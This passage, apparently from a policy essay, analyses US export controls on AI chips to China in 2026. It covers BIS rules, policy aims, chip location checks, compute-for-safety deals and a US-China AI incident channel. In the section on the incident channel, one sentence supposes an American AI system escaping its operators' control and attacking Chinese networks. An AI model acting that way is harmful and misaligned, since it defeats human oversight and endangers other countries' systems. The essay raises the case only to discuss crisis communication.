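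A rule can also reach chips already in use. When BIS tightened its guidance in May 2026, it said legitimate data centre operators could keep using the chips they had, at least ["until further notice"]. The November rule went further, because a change of customer can trigger a licence requirement for chips an operator lawfully installed years ago.

BIS even claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, although it had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The National Law Review openly mocks the claim. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, because Congress has not passed the bill that would have supplied it. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington might tighten any control by reinterpreting it, or that a court might loosen this one.

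### Expiry dates and conditions for relief

The suspension of the affiliates rule was set to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless officials renew this kind of relief, the restriction returns. If the restriction itself had an expiry date, it would instead lapse unless officials renewed it.

An expiring restriction gives the target a stronger assurance of relief because it ends without the sender having to act, which avoids the weakness Pauly identified. The expiry date doesn't make the target weaker or stronger while the restriction is in force. But if Washington routinely renewed the restriction every year, Beijing would soon ignore the date.

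Relief can also depend on what the target does, but the conditions on H200 sales mostly apply to the companies involved, so the Chinese government can't earn a higher cap by meeting them.

### Allied participation

A control is more severe when allies join it, because China has fewer places to buy substitutes, especially for chipmaking tools. It is also harder to reverse, since a deal with the United States doesn't oblige the Netherlands or Japan to resume sales. China may see a joint control as an attempt to encircle it, though allies with more to lose from a trade war might also restrain the United States.

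The November rule puts pressure on countries that don't cooperate. If a government tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department could restrict imports or blacklist companies, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Friendly countries can suffer too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips that lack BIS approval. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gets a presumption that BIS will approve its licences.

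### Three policies

These settings can serve quite different aims. The United States could seek the largest possible lead, keep China a fixed time behind, or sell it enough chips to keep it dependent:

| Setting | Largest possible lead | Fixed lag | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Low, and never raised | Rises as new chips appear | High enough to beat Chinese chips |
| Volume | As little as possible | Capped, so that numbers can't replace quality | Enough to supply most of the market |
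| Chipmaking tools | Banned | Older tools allowed on a similar delay | Banned, so that China keeps buying chips |
| Rented compute | Banned | Same delay as for chips | Allowed |

**The largest possible lead** was Sullivan's stated goal in 2022 and still has support in both parties. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have sponsored the AI Overwatch Act to stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that the bill has reached the final negotiations over an annual defence package that usually passes in December. If a small advantage in AI could decide a war, refusing to give up any of the lead makes sense. The best objection is that this policy sets no limit on the gap, so Chinese leaders have to plan for one of any size.

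When American officials talk about staying ahead, they sometimes mean something less extreme than this. For example, BIS (2026) cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" when it made H200 sales easier in January.

**A fixed lag** would allow exports of older chips as new ones appeared. Trump described something like it in Shenzhen in November, when he told Fox News that Nvidia could sell Blackwells to China in two or three years because it would have something better by then. A fixed lag would give China a limit it could plan around and Nvidia a market for its older products.

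But a fixed delay puts the buyer at a greater disadvantage when progress is faster. If the compute that a given budget buys doubles every year, a buyer three years behind gets an eighth as much for its money. If it triples every year, the buyer gets one twenty-seventh as much. The same policy becomes much harsher if progress speeds up, which is when Chinese leaders would worry most about falling behind. A sender could avoid this by fixing the ratio of the two countries' compute instead of the delay.

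**Dependence** is the policy Sacks defended as a way to hold back Huawei. Nvidia has also lobbied for sales of less advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). The best objection is that dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut China off, and that risk is why Beijing avoids relying on American chips.

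A lag or a ratio fits the formal models better than an unlimited lead does, because it limits how far the target can decline. But the models can't show whether a three-year lag would keep China above its breaking point, and the limit will reassure Chinese leaders only if they believe in it.

### Stated limits

Trump's remark about Blackwell falls far short of an assurance. His term ends in January 2029, so the decision on the sales he described might be left to his successor, and Congress might prohibit them first. According to Vedomosti, by the end of November he was saying that two new Nvidia chips would soon make Blackwell obsolete, but also that China should not get Blackwell chips.

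A published formula would be a more believable limit. For example, China could be allowed to buy any chip three years after its release, up to a set fraction of American purchases. Congress could write the formula into law, which would bind the next president more tightly than a BIS rule. Washington would also need to give up the right to restrict chips that met the formula, even if it later wanted to.

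Beijing would have even more reason to believe a limit if Washington stood to lose something by breaking it. The two governments could tie the schedule to Chinese export licences for rare earth magnets, so that China could stop releasing magnets if Washington stopped releasing chips. That would work only while American manufacturers still needed Chinese magnets.

### Chip location checks

Better information about where chips are could let Washington relax some controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. If exporters could tell when a chip had moved, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have less reason to restrict whole countries.

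One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives over fibre 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer.

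A smuggler who extracted the key could answer from another computer near the server, so the key has to be very hard to copy. The check also does not identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass it, and only the data centre's customer records would reveal the rental.

Governments can make cruder checks without changing the chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. If an operator had imported 50,000 chips but used only enough electricity to run 10,000, officials would know to look for the other 40,000.

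China could also accept location checks on the chips it buys, as evidence that the chips are in civilian data centres. But its officials, who already feared tampering with the H200s, would want their own engineers to examine the design of the checks and confirm that Washington couldn't use them to copy data or switch the chips off.

### Benefits in return for safety

Washington could offer compute in exchange for safety commitments, such as independent tests of China's most capable models before release. Sending the chips in instalments would reduce the risk that China takes them and then ends the tests. For example, Washington could split 100,000 chips into ten instalments of 10,000 and send each one after a successful inspection. If either side cheated, the other would lose at most one instalment's worth. China would have nothing further to gain from inspections once the last instalment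 arrived, so the arrangement would need to continue or lead to another.

Rented compute would be easier to withdraw than chips. If China stopped the tests, an American cloud company could end Chinese access the same day. The November rule restricts rented compute, the form most useful for such a bargain, but BIS could use the rule's case-by-case licences to approve rentals for companies that accepted safety tests. Beijing would probably want some chips as well, because a service that Washington can end in a day is hard to rely on.

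For either offer to work, both governments would have to accept more demanding terms than any they have agreed to so far. The United States would have to specify which tests count and accept the results even when they favor a Chinese laboratory. China would have to give inspectors enough access to find an untested model.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi approved a channel for reporting AI incidents and a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term used in the November chip rule.

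The next exchange was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The exchange had not yet taken place on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

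The conditions for safety talks were not encouraging. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks, because Beijing could see a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom to talk to. The department promoting the dialogue, the Treasury, had also helped write the November rule. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

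If an American AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning through an incident channel might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. Like any hotline, the channel would do much less to calm a government that feared long-term decline.

Beijing would also need a reason to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident. The two sides could build some trust beforehand by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident, naming officials who can answer at any hour, and running drills. Reporting embarrassing accidents that the other side had not discovered would be better evidence of honesty than drills. But these reports would also reveal something about each country's AI programme, so both governments would be tempted to send too few.
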